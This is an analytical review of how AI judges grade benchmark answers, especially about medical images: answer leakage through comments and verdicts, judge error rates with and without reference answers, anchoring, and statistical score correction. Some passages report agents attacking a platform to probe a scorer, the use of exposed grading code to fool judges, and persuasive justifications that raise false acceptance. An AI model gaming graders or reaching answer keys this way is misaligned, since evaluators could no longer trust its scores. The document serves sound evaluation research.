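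If test items come from private data and stay private, a model can't have trained on copies of them, but it may still be familiar with similar cases or use clues in the answer options. Researchers have to test for both by removing or swapping the images.

### Written explanations returned to the model

Some evaluations let the model revise its answer after reading the judge's comments. If the judge has seen the reference answer and writes that the pneumothorax is on the right, the model can copy that into its revised answer.

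*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using mathematics, programming and puzzles instead of medical images. A student model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a teacher model commented on every failed attempt. The teacher was given either no answer, the final answer or the full solution, and was always told not to give the answer away. The researchers used another language model to check for leaks in two of the four task sets. It found them in at most 5% of comments, and consistently least often when the teacher did not have the answer.

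A student that needs all ten attempts reads nine comments. If each comment had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

Withholding the answer also made some of the comments much less useful. On a set of language puzzles, students solved 46.3% within ten attempts when the teacher had the answer and 19.5% when it did not. On olympiad mathematics the difference was small. Some of the gain on the puzzles could be leakage that the audit missed, but a teacher that cannot solve a puzzle can also give little useful feedback on it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that systems performed worse, both in following instructions and in answering questions, after revising their work on the advice of a judge that lacked the material the answers had to be consistent with. On questions with a single right answer, giving the judge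 a reference helped.

*In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes a method in which the commenting model has the reference answer. The prompt forbids the model to reveal it, and a later step masks any passage that does. This works for explicit statements but would probably miss a comment such as "you have the right disease but the wrong side", from which a model that answered "left pneumothorax" could infer the correct answer. A judge without the reference could write the same comment after reading the radiograph correctly, so withholding the reference would not reliably prevent this leak either.

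### Verdicts returned to the model

The verdict alone can reveal the answer. Suppose the radiograph question has five options, and the model may try again after each wrong answer. Once the judge has correctly rejected four options, the fifth must be the reference answer. A model that knows no radiology would be right 20% of the time with one attempt, 60% with three and always with five. On a yes-or-no question, one "wrong" verdict reveals the answer. Hiding the reference from the judge doesn't stop this leak, because a judge that correctly works out the answer from the image gives the model the same verdicts.

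Withholding the reference weakens this leak only to the extent that it makes the judge less accurate. Without the reference, a judge might wrongly reject 20% of correct answers and wrongly accept 20% of wrong ones, with independent errors. The probability that it rejects the first four options is 0.8⁴ = 0.41 if the fifth is correct, and 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.10 if any particular one of the first four is. After four rejections, the fifth option's chance of being correct has therefore risen from 20% to 0.41/(0.41 + 4 × 0.10), or about 50%. The leak is still substantial, and the evaluator has accepted a judge that gets one verdict in five wrong.

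Open questions leak their answers more slowly because there are more possible answers to eliminate. But if a model is told that "left pneumothorax" is wrong, the obvious next guess is "right pneumothorax".

In one condition, Cupiał and colleagues let the student retry without comments. Each run stopped at the first correct answer, so the student could infer from being asked to continue that its last attempt had failed. On olympiad mathematics, the share of problems solved within ten attempts was 20.7 percentage points higher than the share solved on the first. With comments from the best available teacher, the gain was 36.9 points. Across the four task sets, retries without comments produced between 43% and 56% of the gain seen with the best teacher. Much of the gain without comments comes from extra computation and luck, not information from the verdicts. Still, a score that counts a success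 on any of ten attempts is not comparable with a score from one attempt.

Developers can also extract answers from total scores. A team can submit its answers to a yes-or-no benchmark, change one of them and submit again. The new total shows whether the change was right. Private test servers hide the answer key from developers but still return scores.

### Verdicts as training reward

Verdicts can also change the model permanently if developers use them as a reward in training. In *MediX-R1*, Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) trained a medical vision-language model this way. The model wrote five answers for each image and question. A small judge, Qwen3-4B, compared each answer with the reference and returned YES (1) or NO (0).

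The training method scores each answer against the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the judge's verdict were the only reward and the judge accepted one answer out of five, the average would be 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The accepted answer would then score (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2 and each of the others −0.5, and training would make answers like the accepted one more likely. The actual reward also included points for similarity to the reference, for the right format and for naming the type of image.

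The purpose of this procedure is to pass on the reference answers, which causes no leak as long as the questions are not the test questions. Mullappilly and colleagues took their roughly 51,000 examples from the official training sets of four public datasets and tested the model on the same datasets' test sets. This is normal practice, but it means the model can learn patterns specific to each dataset, and the text-only model's success on ReXVQA shows how much such patterns can help.

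Running the same procedure on test questions would cause contamination even if developers withheld the reference from the judge, because every accurate verdict would still push the model towards the reference answer. An inaccurate judge would leak less, but it would train the model to repeat the judge's mistakes. A judge that has the reference can still make mistakes too. Mullappilly and colleagues found that the model was rewarded for incorrect answers, and they combined several kinds of reward partly to limit this.

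### Keys and grading code within reach

An agent, a model that can run commands and open files, may be able to find the answers itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluators METR, reports that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

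Withholding the reference from the judge keeps an agent from reading it only if the judge's prompt was the copy the agent could reach. An answer key stored in the same folder as the images is still readable. Exposed grading code lets an agent tailor its answers to the judge without knowing the reference, and a judge with no reference to check those answers against may be easier to fool. The judge can have the reference without exposing it to the agent if the evaluator collects all the answers first and grades them on a machine the agent cannot reach.

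## How well do graders do without the reference answer?

Graders are much less accurate without the reference answer, and they err mostly by accepting wrong answers. They do worst on questions they can't answer themselves, which may make up most of a hard medical benchmark. As a result, weak models score too high and only slightly below strong ones.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

One of the clearest experiments, in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), used 1,200 responses from six language models to 200 text-only questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each response, using a reference solution that a person had written or corrected. Five of the six models then judged the responses with no reference, with each using its own answer as the reference, and with the human reference.

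The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Those GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Those GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Without a reference, the judge has to solve the question and then compare its solution with the response. If it solves the question wrongly, it will tend to reject correct responses and accept those that share its mistake. Giving the judge its own answer as the reference adds no information, which is why agreement on the failed questions barely changes. With a human reference, the judge only has to make the comparison, which GPT-4o could do whether or not it could have solved the question.

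Most of this difference doesn't show in the overall figure, because GPT-4o had answered about 70% of the questions correctly and the ones it failed had little weight in the average. On a harder benchmark, such as the open disease questions in *RadImageNet-VQA*, the failed questions would probably dominate the average. The overall kappa is higher than both subgroup values because responses to easy questions are more often right, and a judge gains some agreement just by accepting them more often.

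In a second task, the judges saw one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the better one. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference raised kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered kappa from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it had answered wrongly. With the human reference, kappa on the wrongly answered questions was 0.80.

A good reference can also make up for a weak judge. With the human reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached 0.63 on the first task, higher than GPT-4o's score without it. GPT-4o answers that people had checked worked almost as well as human references, but deliberately wrong references were worse than none.

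The analysts worked from the same reference solutions that the judges received in the third condition, so some of their agreement may come from the shared source. Krumdick and colleagues had each finance solution checked at least twice, which limits this problem. Newer models have superseded all five judges. A stronger judge can solve more questions and would presumably grade better without a reference, but benchmark makers also keep writing harder questions.

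### Small models checking medical images

A judge grading answers about medical images without the reference has to read the image as well as understand the question. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this, using a procedure called VeriMap. The study used six open vision-language models, three of them medical. Each had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The questions came from five medical datasets, including VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA.

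Each model first answered a question about an image. In a new conversation, the same model then received the image, the question and its own answer, but not the reference answer, and had to say whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Balanced accuracy averaged about 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

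The researchers used a text-only judge that had the reference answer to determine which answers were wrong. An expert who marked 100 of the same answers agreed with that judge on 98. The two judging tasks differ in more than whether the judge has the reference, but the contrast gives a rough idea of how much easier it is to compare two texts than to check an answer against an image.

Some models hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers took 68 yes-or-no questions on which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted one answer and asked it about the opposite answer, which it also accepted in 63 cases. A judge like this would accept that a radiograph shows a pneumothorax and, in a separate conversation, that it doesn't.

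In a smaller comparison of five models, false acceptance was also 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. The questions were not matched for difficulty, so the difference may not be due to the medical content itself.

### Accepting one's own mistakes

A model that accepts its own wrong answers may be lenient toward its own answers in particular, or it may accept everything. To separate the two explanations, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts. Their statistical analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing each model's mistakes were.

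All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds of accepting an error were from 2.32 times (Lingshu-7B) to 8.53 times (MedGemma-1.5-4B) as high when the judge had written the answer itself. If a judge accepted half of other models' errors, it would accept about 70% of its own at the lowest ratio and about 90% at the highest.

Part of this is ordinary self-preference, since the models also favored their own correct answers. But in a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the preference was about 7 points stronger for the wrong ones. This fits the idea that a model misreads an image the same way twice, although the experiment cannot rule out other causes, such as a familiar style. The 71.0% therefore applies to models checking their own work, and a judge from a different family should do somewhat better.

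### Why a second look rarely helps

Jin and colleagues tested two possible reasons a judge might accept a wrong answer: it isn't using the image, or the proposed answer has anchored it.

For the first, they replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset, where possible one used for the same type of question, and asked the judges for a new verdict. The judges still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. The replacement may sometimes have shown the same finding, so these figures don't prove that the judges ignored the image. But if the judges had relied on the image when they accepted correct answers and not when they accepted wrong ones, the gap between the two figures should have been much larger. Drawing a box around the relevant part of the image made no clear difference.

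For the second, they hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the question again. When the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated it or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a closer analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct.

One way to blind a judge is to have it answer the question before it sees the candidate answer, but this worked badly when the judge was the same model as the one under test. After comparing its own answer with the candidate's, the judge accepted about 90% of wrong answers, even more than when it didn't answer first. Blinding prevents one reader from influencing another, but it cannot help if both readers are the same model with the same weaknesses.

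Poor vision is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, five of the models had to check claims about, for example, whether a marked structure lay left or right of the middle of the image. They were right 48% of the time. When the prompt included the structure's horizontal position, which settles the question, they were still right only 57% of the time. A larger model would probably not make such mistakes when given the decisive fact.

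### How MirageCheck works

Jin and colleagues designed a repair, MirageCheck, around the idea that a judge should test one specific visual difference instead of solving the whole question again. It rechecks only the answers that the judge has accepted, and the same model carries out every step in a separate conversation. Suppose the judge has accepted "left pneumothorax":

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing the accepted answer. It might say "right pneumothorax".
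2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would decide between them, such as "On which side of the chest is there air outside the lung?"
3. In the Measure step, the model sees the image and this new question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In the Bind step, the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without the image, and picks the answer that the observation supports.

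The acceptance stands only if the model picks the original answer. The second answer only shows what needs checking and never counts as a vote against the first.

Averaged over the six models, MirageCheck reduced false acceptance from 71.0% to 44.8%. The best competing method, in which the judge describes the image before seeing the answer, reduced it to 59.4%. The paper's averages by dataset show a slightly different fall for MirageCheck, from 72.9% to 39.5%. MirageCheck also raised balanced accuracy from about 55% to 60%.

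On PMC-VQA, MirageCheck reduced false acceptance from 72% to 40% but raised false rejection from 15% to 31%. It did not improve balanced accuracy on MedXpert-QA, the hardest of the five datasets for these judges. It also needs about nine model calls per answer. The extra calls alone don't explain the gain, because a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts still accepted 76% of wrong answers in a test where MirageCheck accepted 56%.

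The researchers also gave the verdicts back to the model over five rounds to let it revise its answers. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary verdicts but ended at 41.3% with MirageCheck, so the better judge prevented the decline without improving the answers.

MirageCheck is a worthwhile improvement for a deployed model that has to check its own answers without an answer key. It is not good enough for scoring a benchmark, because the judge still accepts four or five of every ten wrong answers.

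### The same judge with and without the key

Few studies have had one judge grade the same answers about medical images with and without the reference answer. When Yang and colleagues withheld the reference from their judge, Lingshu-32B, a mid-sized model from 2025, scores on visual questions rose by 0.33 points on average. All seven systems they tested scored higher, but Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point, while the weakest two, RadFM and Show-o, gained about 0.05.

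The better models may have gained more because their wrong answers are more plausible. In one example, Qwen3-VL mistook a heart marked with a red box for the liver and described the liver's usual position to support its answer. The judge gave the accuracy of its findings 2 out of 5 with the reference and 4 without it. The overall score rose from 2 to 3.

Three clinicians, from radiology, ultrasound and pathology, rated 1,000 cases to check this judge. Its overall scores differed from theirs by 0.95 points on average, and the weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.595. Agreement was lower on the accuracy of clinical findings, with a kappa of 0.484. The average difference is large compared with the effect of 0.33. The audit also included image editing and image generation, and it reports one set of figures for all conditions combined, so the results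 don't show whether the reference brought the judge's scores closer to the clinicians'.

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) measured how well judges do with and without reference answers. Its questions come from patients who sent photographs of skin problems or wounds and wanted advice, and doctors wrote several reference answers to each. Two judges scored other models' answers with zero to three references, and practising doctors rated the same answers. The table shows how well the judges' scores correlated with the doctors' overall ratings for the English questions, averaged over three measures of correlation.

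| Photographs and judge | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Skin, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Wounds, GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Wounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

On skin questions, the first reference more than doubled the correlation, and further references added little or nothing. On wound questions, each additional reference helped. The judges without a reference received the photographs, but these did not make up for the missing answer.

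The judges did better with the reference than without it, even on questions like these, where having several good answers gives the strongest reason to withhold it. The correlations are modest in every column, though. References can also make a judge too strict. GPT-4o gave the doctors' own answers an average of only 0.55 out of 1 when it compared them with other doctors' answers. Newer models have since superseded both judges.

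*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some weaker evidence. In this study, 32 models and three general practitioners chose the better of two answers to medical image questions. Many of the open models agreed with the doctors only 52% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision was close to chance. The doctors were also judging qualities such as completeness and creativity, so a disagreement does not always mean that the model missed an error. The models are also old now.

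### Larger judges and plausible explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges, from small open models to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. The judges graded 180 answers written by GPT-5.4 mini, 96 of them wrong and 84 correct. They received the image but no reference answer.

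The researchers kept each answer fixed and presented it with no explanation, with an ordinary justification of a few sentences, with the reasoning that had led to it, or with an argument written using one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows the effect of the ordinary justification.

| Judge | False acceptance, answer only | With justification | False rejection, answer only | With justification |
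|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% | 32.3% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 72.9% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 61.5% | 22.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.2% | 74.0% | 27.4% | 9.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 57.6% | 70.3% | 23.3% | 12.6% |

Even without an explanation, these judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the problem isn't limited to very small models. GPT-5.4 mini, which was judging its own answers, accepted 82.3%, the most of any judge. This fits what Jin and colleagues found about models and their own errors.

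GPT-5.4 answered only 58.9% of the questions correctly in the main test, even though the researchers had removed every question it failed when using extended thinking. This is presumably because it was reasoning less in the main test. Evaluators without a reference answer should probably let the judge think for longer, although the study did not test how much this would help.

On average, judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 points when the answers came with an ordinary justification. The drop was similar with the model's own reasoning (13.8 points) and with deliberate persuasion (12.5 points). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite effect. The content of the explanation mattered, since generic filler had little effect and reasoning copied from a different question made judges more likely to reject the answer.

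Judges also rejected fewer correct answers when they saw an explanation. Cai and colleagues analysed this with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a judge distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones and how readily it accepts answers. On average, the judges accepted answers more readily, with no clear change in their ability to distinguish correct from wrong. This shift is barely visible in plain accuracy, which fell by less than two points because the extra correct answers that the judges accepted nearly balanced the extra wrong ones.

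At the average rates in the table, a model that is right half the time would score 67% if it gave only its answers and 79% if it justified them. If a leaderboard let only some models explain their answers, its rankings would reflect writing habits as well as accuracy.

Replacing the image with a blank made judges worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 comparisons. Judges also did better on questions they could answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly and rejected 84% of wrong answers, compared with 42.4% on the main set. The wrong answers to the easy questions were deliberately made up and may have been easier to spot, but the pattern matches what Krumdick and colleagues found in text. Persuasive arguments still lowered the rejection rate on the easy questions from 84% to 77%.

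Changing the prompt helped some judges. Telling them to be conservative raised the rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. But the conservative instruction added 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and subtracted one point for InternVL3.5-8B, so an evaluator would have to test it on the judge they plan to use. Giving the judge only the final answer would be simpler, where the benchmark's format allows it.

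### What the errors do to a score

Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *F* the judge's false acceptance rate and *R* its false rejection rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − *R* of the correct answers and a share *F* of the wrong ones, so the score is

*s* = *a*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *a*)*F*

Jin and colleagues report a false acceptance rate of 71%, and they measured an *R* close to 15% on PMC-VQA. With rates of 71% and 15%, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.71 = 78.0%. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.71 = 80.8%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 2.8 points.

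The formula is equivalent to *s* = *F* + *a*(1 − *R* − *F*), where 1 − *R* − *F* is the factor by which Collot and colleagues showed that gaps shrink. A model that gets everything wrong scores 71% and one that gets everything right scores 85%, so all scores fall within a 14-point range. Scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below *F*/(*F* + *R*), about 83% here, and too low for models above it.

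The next table applies the formula to other judges. The last row is the text-only Qwen3-30B judge described earlier. That judge was given the reference answer, and its error rates come from a sample with an unusually large share of disputed answers.

| Judge | *F* | *R* | Score if 50% right | Score if 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small models, with *R* assumed | 71% | 15% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
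| Average of 14 judges, medical images, answer only | 63.5% | 24.8% | 69.4% | 71.7% |
| The same, with a justification | 72.9% | 13.8% | 79.6% | 82.2% |
| MirageCheck on PMC-VQA | 40.3% | 31.4% | 54.4% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all images, answer only | 38.5% | 9.5% | 64.5% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-30B with the reference | 25% | 4% | 60.6% | 74.8% |

On medical images, the 14 judges on average separate the two scores no better than the small models do, and with a justification their error rates are almost the same as in the first row. Gemini 3.1 Pro is by far the most useful reference-free judge here because it preserves about half of the true gap, but it still scores the weaker model nearly 15 points too high.

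### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows *F* and *R* can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

*a* = (*s* − *F*)/(1 − *R* − *F*)

A score of 80.8% then gives (0.808 − 0.71)/0.14 = 70%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction divides by 0.14, which multiplies every error by about seven. On 1,000 questions, chance alone makes a score of 80.8% uncertain by about 2.4 points in either direction, and the correction widens this to about 17 points. The evaluator would need nearly 38 times as many questions to estimate the accuracy as precisely as with a perfect judge.

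Errors in *F* matter even more. Suppose the judge gives a model a score of 78%. The model's true accuracy is 63% if *F* is 66%, 50% if *F* is 71%, and 22% if *F* is 76%. Estimating *F* to within five points takes expert verdicts on about 320 wrong answers, and even then all three accuracies remain possible. Using a value of *F* measured on another benchmark is riskier still, since judges accept more wrong answers when the questions are harder for them.

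The correction works much better with a more accurate judge. With Qwen3-30B's error rates from the table, the divisor is 0.71 and the uncertainty grows by less than 50%.

### How rankings flip

A grader's error rates often differ between models, because some models' mistakes are easier to accept as correct. If the rates were the same for every model, the ranking would be right, apart from chance.

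Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 50%, and the grader rejects 15% of the correct answers from each (*R*). If the grader accepts 71% of A's wrong answers (*F*), A scores 80.8%. B overtakes A once *F* for B exceeds (0.808 − 0.425)/0.50 = 76.6%. A difference of about six points in how often the grader accepts their wrong answers is therefore enough to reverse a true lead of 20 points. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, an ordinary justification raised false acceptance by about twice that much and also reduced false rejection.

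Using the model under test as the judge can have the same effect. If B is also the judge and accepts 71% of its own errors, the smallest odds ratio that Jin and colleagues measured implies that B accepts roughly 51% of A's errors. B then scores 78% and A about 75%. The calculation is rough because it applies an average odds ratio to a single pair of models and assumes that *R* stays the same.

Rankings can stay the same when graders don't have the reference, as they did for the seven systems that Yang and colleagues tested on visual questions. With the reference, the systems' average scores ranged from 1.59 to 4.04, and most were far enough from the next in rank that some distortion would not change their order. The top two were only 0.04 points apart, but they kept their order because both scores rose by about the same amount without the reference.

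Evaluators can also correct for this by measuring *F* and *R* separately for each model. This requires experts, or a judge with the reference, to mark several hundred answers from every model on the leaderboard, including each new model before it can join.

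## What goes wrong when the grader sees the reference answer?

Judges usually grade more accurately with the reference answer than without it, but they can misuse it in four ways. A judge may overlook a flaw because the reference makes the answer look right (anchoring). It may overrule the reference in favor of its own answer. It may reject correct answers that the reference leaves out, or rely on the reference even when it has better evidence. The experiments described here used text and computer code, not medical images, so applying their results to radiographs takes some inference.

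### Anchoring on the reference

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges grade the same plans with and without a reference. Each plan was a model's response to a user's request, listing the software functions to run, in order. A program compared every plan with a correct one and scored four aspects, including the choice of functions and their order. The researchers measured how closely each judge's scores matched the program's. A person who checked 480 of the program's scores agreed with 92.7% of them.

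Among the hard requests, the researchers found 1,322 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored some aspect of a flawed plan too high only when it saw the reference. In one case, a user whose cloud computing bill had reached $4,800 after 15 days asked whether it would exceed an $8,000 budget. The plan's first function needed a predicted trend that had not yet been produced. Gemini identified the missing input when grading without the reference, but when it saw the reference, it wrote that the functions were independent and could run in any order, and it gave full marks for order.

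Gemini sometimes missed the real flaw even when it graded without the reference. In another case, a user wanted to know how long a cheese would keep, and the plan lacked the final step to calculate this. With the reference, Gemini gave the plan full marks for order. Without it, Gemini took off half a mark for a repeated function call but did not mention the missing step.

The count also leaves out any cases in which the reference corrected a score that was too generous, so it can't show whether the reference did more harm than good. The averages are better evidence on that. Over all requests, the reference lowered agreement with the program by 3.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4, but raised it from 85.6% to 89.1% for QwQ-32B, a smaller open model. On the hard requests, it also raised agreement for GPT-5.4 on plans from four of the five plan-writing models.

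Verma and colleagues then gave two of the judges a reference from a different request. On requests of medium difficulty, Gemini's agreement with the program was 86.4% with the right reference, 86.4% with the wrong one and 92.1% with none. If Gemini had compared each plan with the wrong reference, it would have rejected almost every plan and its agreement would have fallen sharply. It seems to have made little use of the reference's content and to have graded differently just because a reference was present. QwQ-32B did as well with a wrong reference as with none, which suggests that it detected the mismatch and graded the plan without using the reference.

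### Anchoring on earlier scores

Judges can also anchor on a previous judge's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight judges to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also contained an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with this information than without it. The drop was 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a pass mark of 4, the pass rate under Claude fell by 22 percentage points.

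In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.0 when it was shown no earlier score and about 4.4 when it was shown one, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. As with Gemini and the wrong reference, the presence of the information mattered more than its content. On a summarisation task, however, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores when the earlier score was higher.

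Seeing earlier labels had a similar effect on decisions with a right answer. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 marketing messages that an older model had put in the wrong category. It corrected 21.6% of them when it could not see the old label and 11.3% when it could. On 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when it was shown a wrong label for each.

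Telling the judge to disregard the earlier label prevented that last drop, but a similar warning did not help with scores on the summarisation task. Leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt is more reliable and, like hiding the model's name, removes no evidence the judge could use.

Showing judges a reference answer with its mark can also bias their marks toward it. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges mark answers from 1 to 5 after seeing an example answer with its mark. When the example had a mark from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give similar marks.

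Examples with full marks did not have this effect, and they produced some of the closest agreement with human scores. With them, GPT-4o still gave about 46% of answers a different mark than it did without an example, but many of these changes were presumably corrections, since its agreement with the human scores improved. Designers of a medical benchmark with partial credit should therefore be careful about showing the judge "pneumothorax" as an example of an answer worth half marks.

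### Ignoring the reference

A judge that knows a lot may trust its own knowledge over the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested thirteen judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones. One item asks the judge to complete the sentence "Iceland is made up of a series of…", where the original reference is "volcanoes" and the swapped one is "glaciers". The researchers wrote a candidate answer to match each reference, which gave four pairings:

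| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| volcanoes | volcanoes | accept |
| volcanoes | glaciers | reject |
| glaciers | glaciers | accept |
| glaciers | volcanoes | reject |

The judge is meant to compare the candidate with the reference, so the last two verdicts are correct even though the reference is false. Accuracy with the original reference is the average over the first two rows, and accuracy with the swapped reference is the average over the last two.

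The researchers swapped references in two main ways. A random swap uses the answer to another question in the same dataset, so the new reference is often absurd. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer, like "glaciers". The next table shows how often five of the judges gave the right verdict on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Random swap: original reference | Random swap: swapped reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Plausible swap: swapped reference |
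|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

After a random swap of the reference answer, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the reference, presumably because they were false. But it also rejected 85.5% of the true answers because they didn't match, so it wasn't simply grading from its own knowledge. With a badly wrong key, GPT-4o would therefore reject most answers, right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B came closer to grading from its own knowledge, accepting 76.9% of the true answers that contradicted the swapped reference.

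Several results point to a conflict between the reference and the judge's own answer. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own answer to the question, accuracy hardly fell on the dataset they examined. Judges also followed the swapped reference more often on questions about fast-changing facts, where their own answers were probably less fixed. They ignored it more often when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one.

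Telling the judge to rely only on the reference helped only a little. After a random swap, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by 34.1 points with this instruction, compared with 48.7 points under the standard prompt. Asking it to reason step by step increased the fall to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which this request had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge overruled the reference in its reasoning. In one, the swapped reference gave Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell. The judge corrected this to Shere Khan and rejected the answer that matched the reference.

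A person might well object to a randomly swapped reference too, so random swaps probably exaggerate the problem. A real mistake in an answer key is more likely to resemble a plausible swap. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced GPT-4o's fall on SciQ, from 22.0 to 17.8 points, and GPT-5 lost just over one point.

### Inheriting gaps in the reference

A judge that follows the reference closely will also reject correct answers that the reference leaves out. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, people checked the facts in 624 short answers to general-knowledge questions. A judge that compared the answers with lists of accepted references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, most of them because the references were incomplete. Judges without a reference usually make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers.

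In a later sample, the researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marked correct were wrong. Matching the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but failing to match it is much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.

The researchers built a grader called FactForm around this difference. If an answer matches a reference, FactForm generally accepts it. Otherwise, it uses a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A language model writes the note from the question alone, so the answer being graded can't influence which facts the note contains.

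The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers, 400 of which people checked. On a scale from 0 to 1, FactForm gave correct answers an average of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a judge that had only the references. It also scored wrong answers slightly higher, at an average of 0.07 compared with 0.03. FactForm cost about four times as much per answer. The reference-only judge was more accurate on the answers the dataset had marked as correct, and the researchers concluded that a complete and current set of references is hard to outperform.

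Wrong rejections can also distort studies of whether a model's confidence is justified. These studies often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a correct answer with 100% confidence, and an adjusted version gives the same answer with 72% confidence. The original scores (1 − 1)² = 0 and the adjusted version scores (0.72 − 1)² = 0.08. If the grader wrongly rejects the answer, the scores become 1 and 0.52, and the adjusted version looks better.

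The researchers saw this happen on 141 answers. Adjustments chosen using exact matching seemed to improve the Brier score by 0.239, but worsened it by 0.103 when people graded the same answers. On new questions the harm was smaller and may have been due to chance. Exact matching had missed 42% of the correct answers, far more than a good judge would miss. The language model judges that the researchers tried led to the right choice on the 141 answers as a whole.

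### Displacing better evidence

A correct reference can still make a judge less accurate if the judge uses it instead of better evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* showed this with news summaries. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for factual errors in 632 sentences, about half of which contained one. Along with the summary under review, it received the original article, a human-written reference summary, both, or neither.

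| Extra material | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
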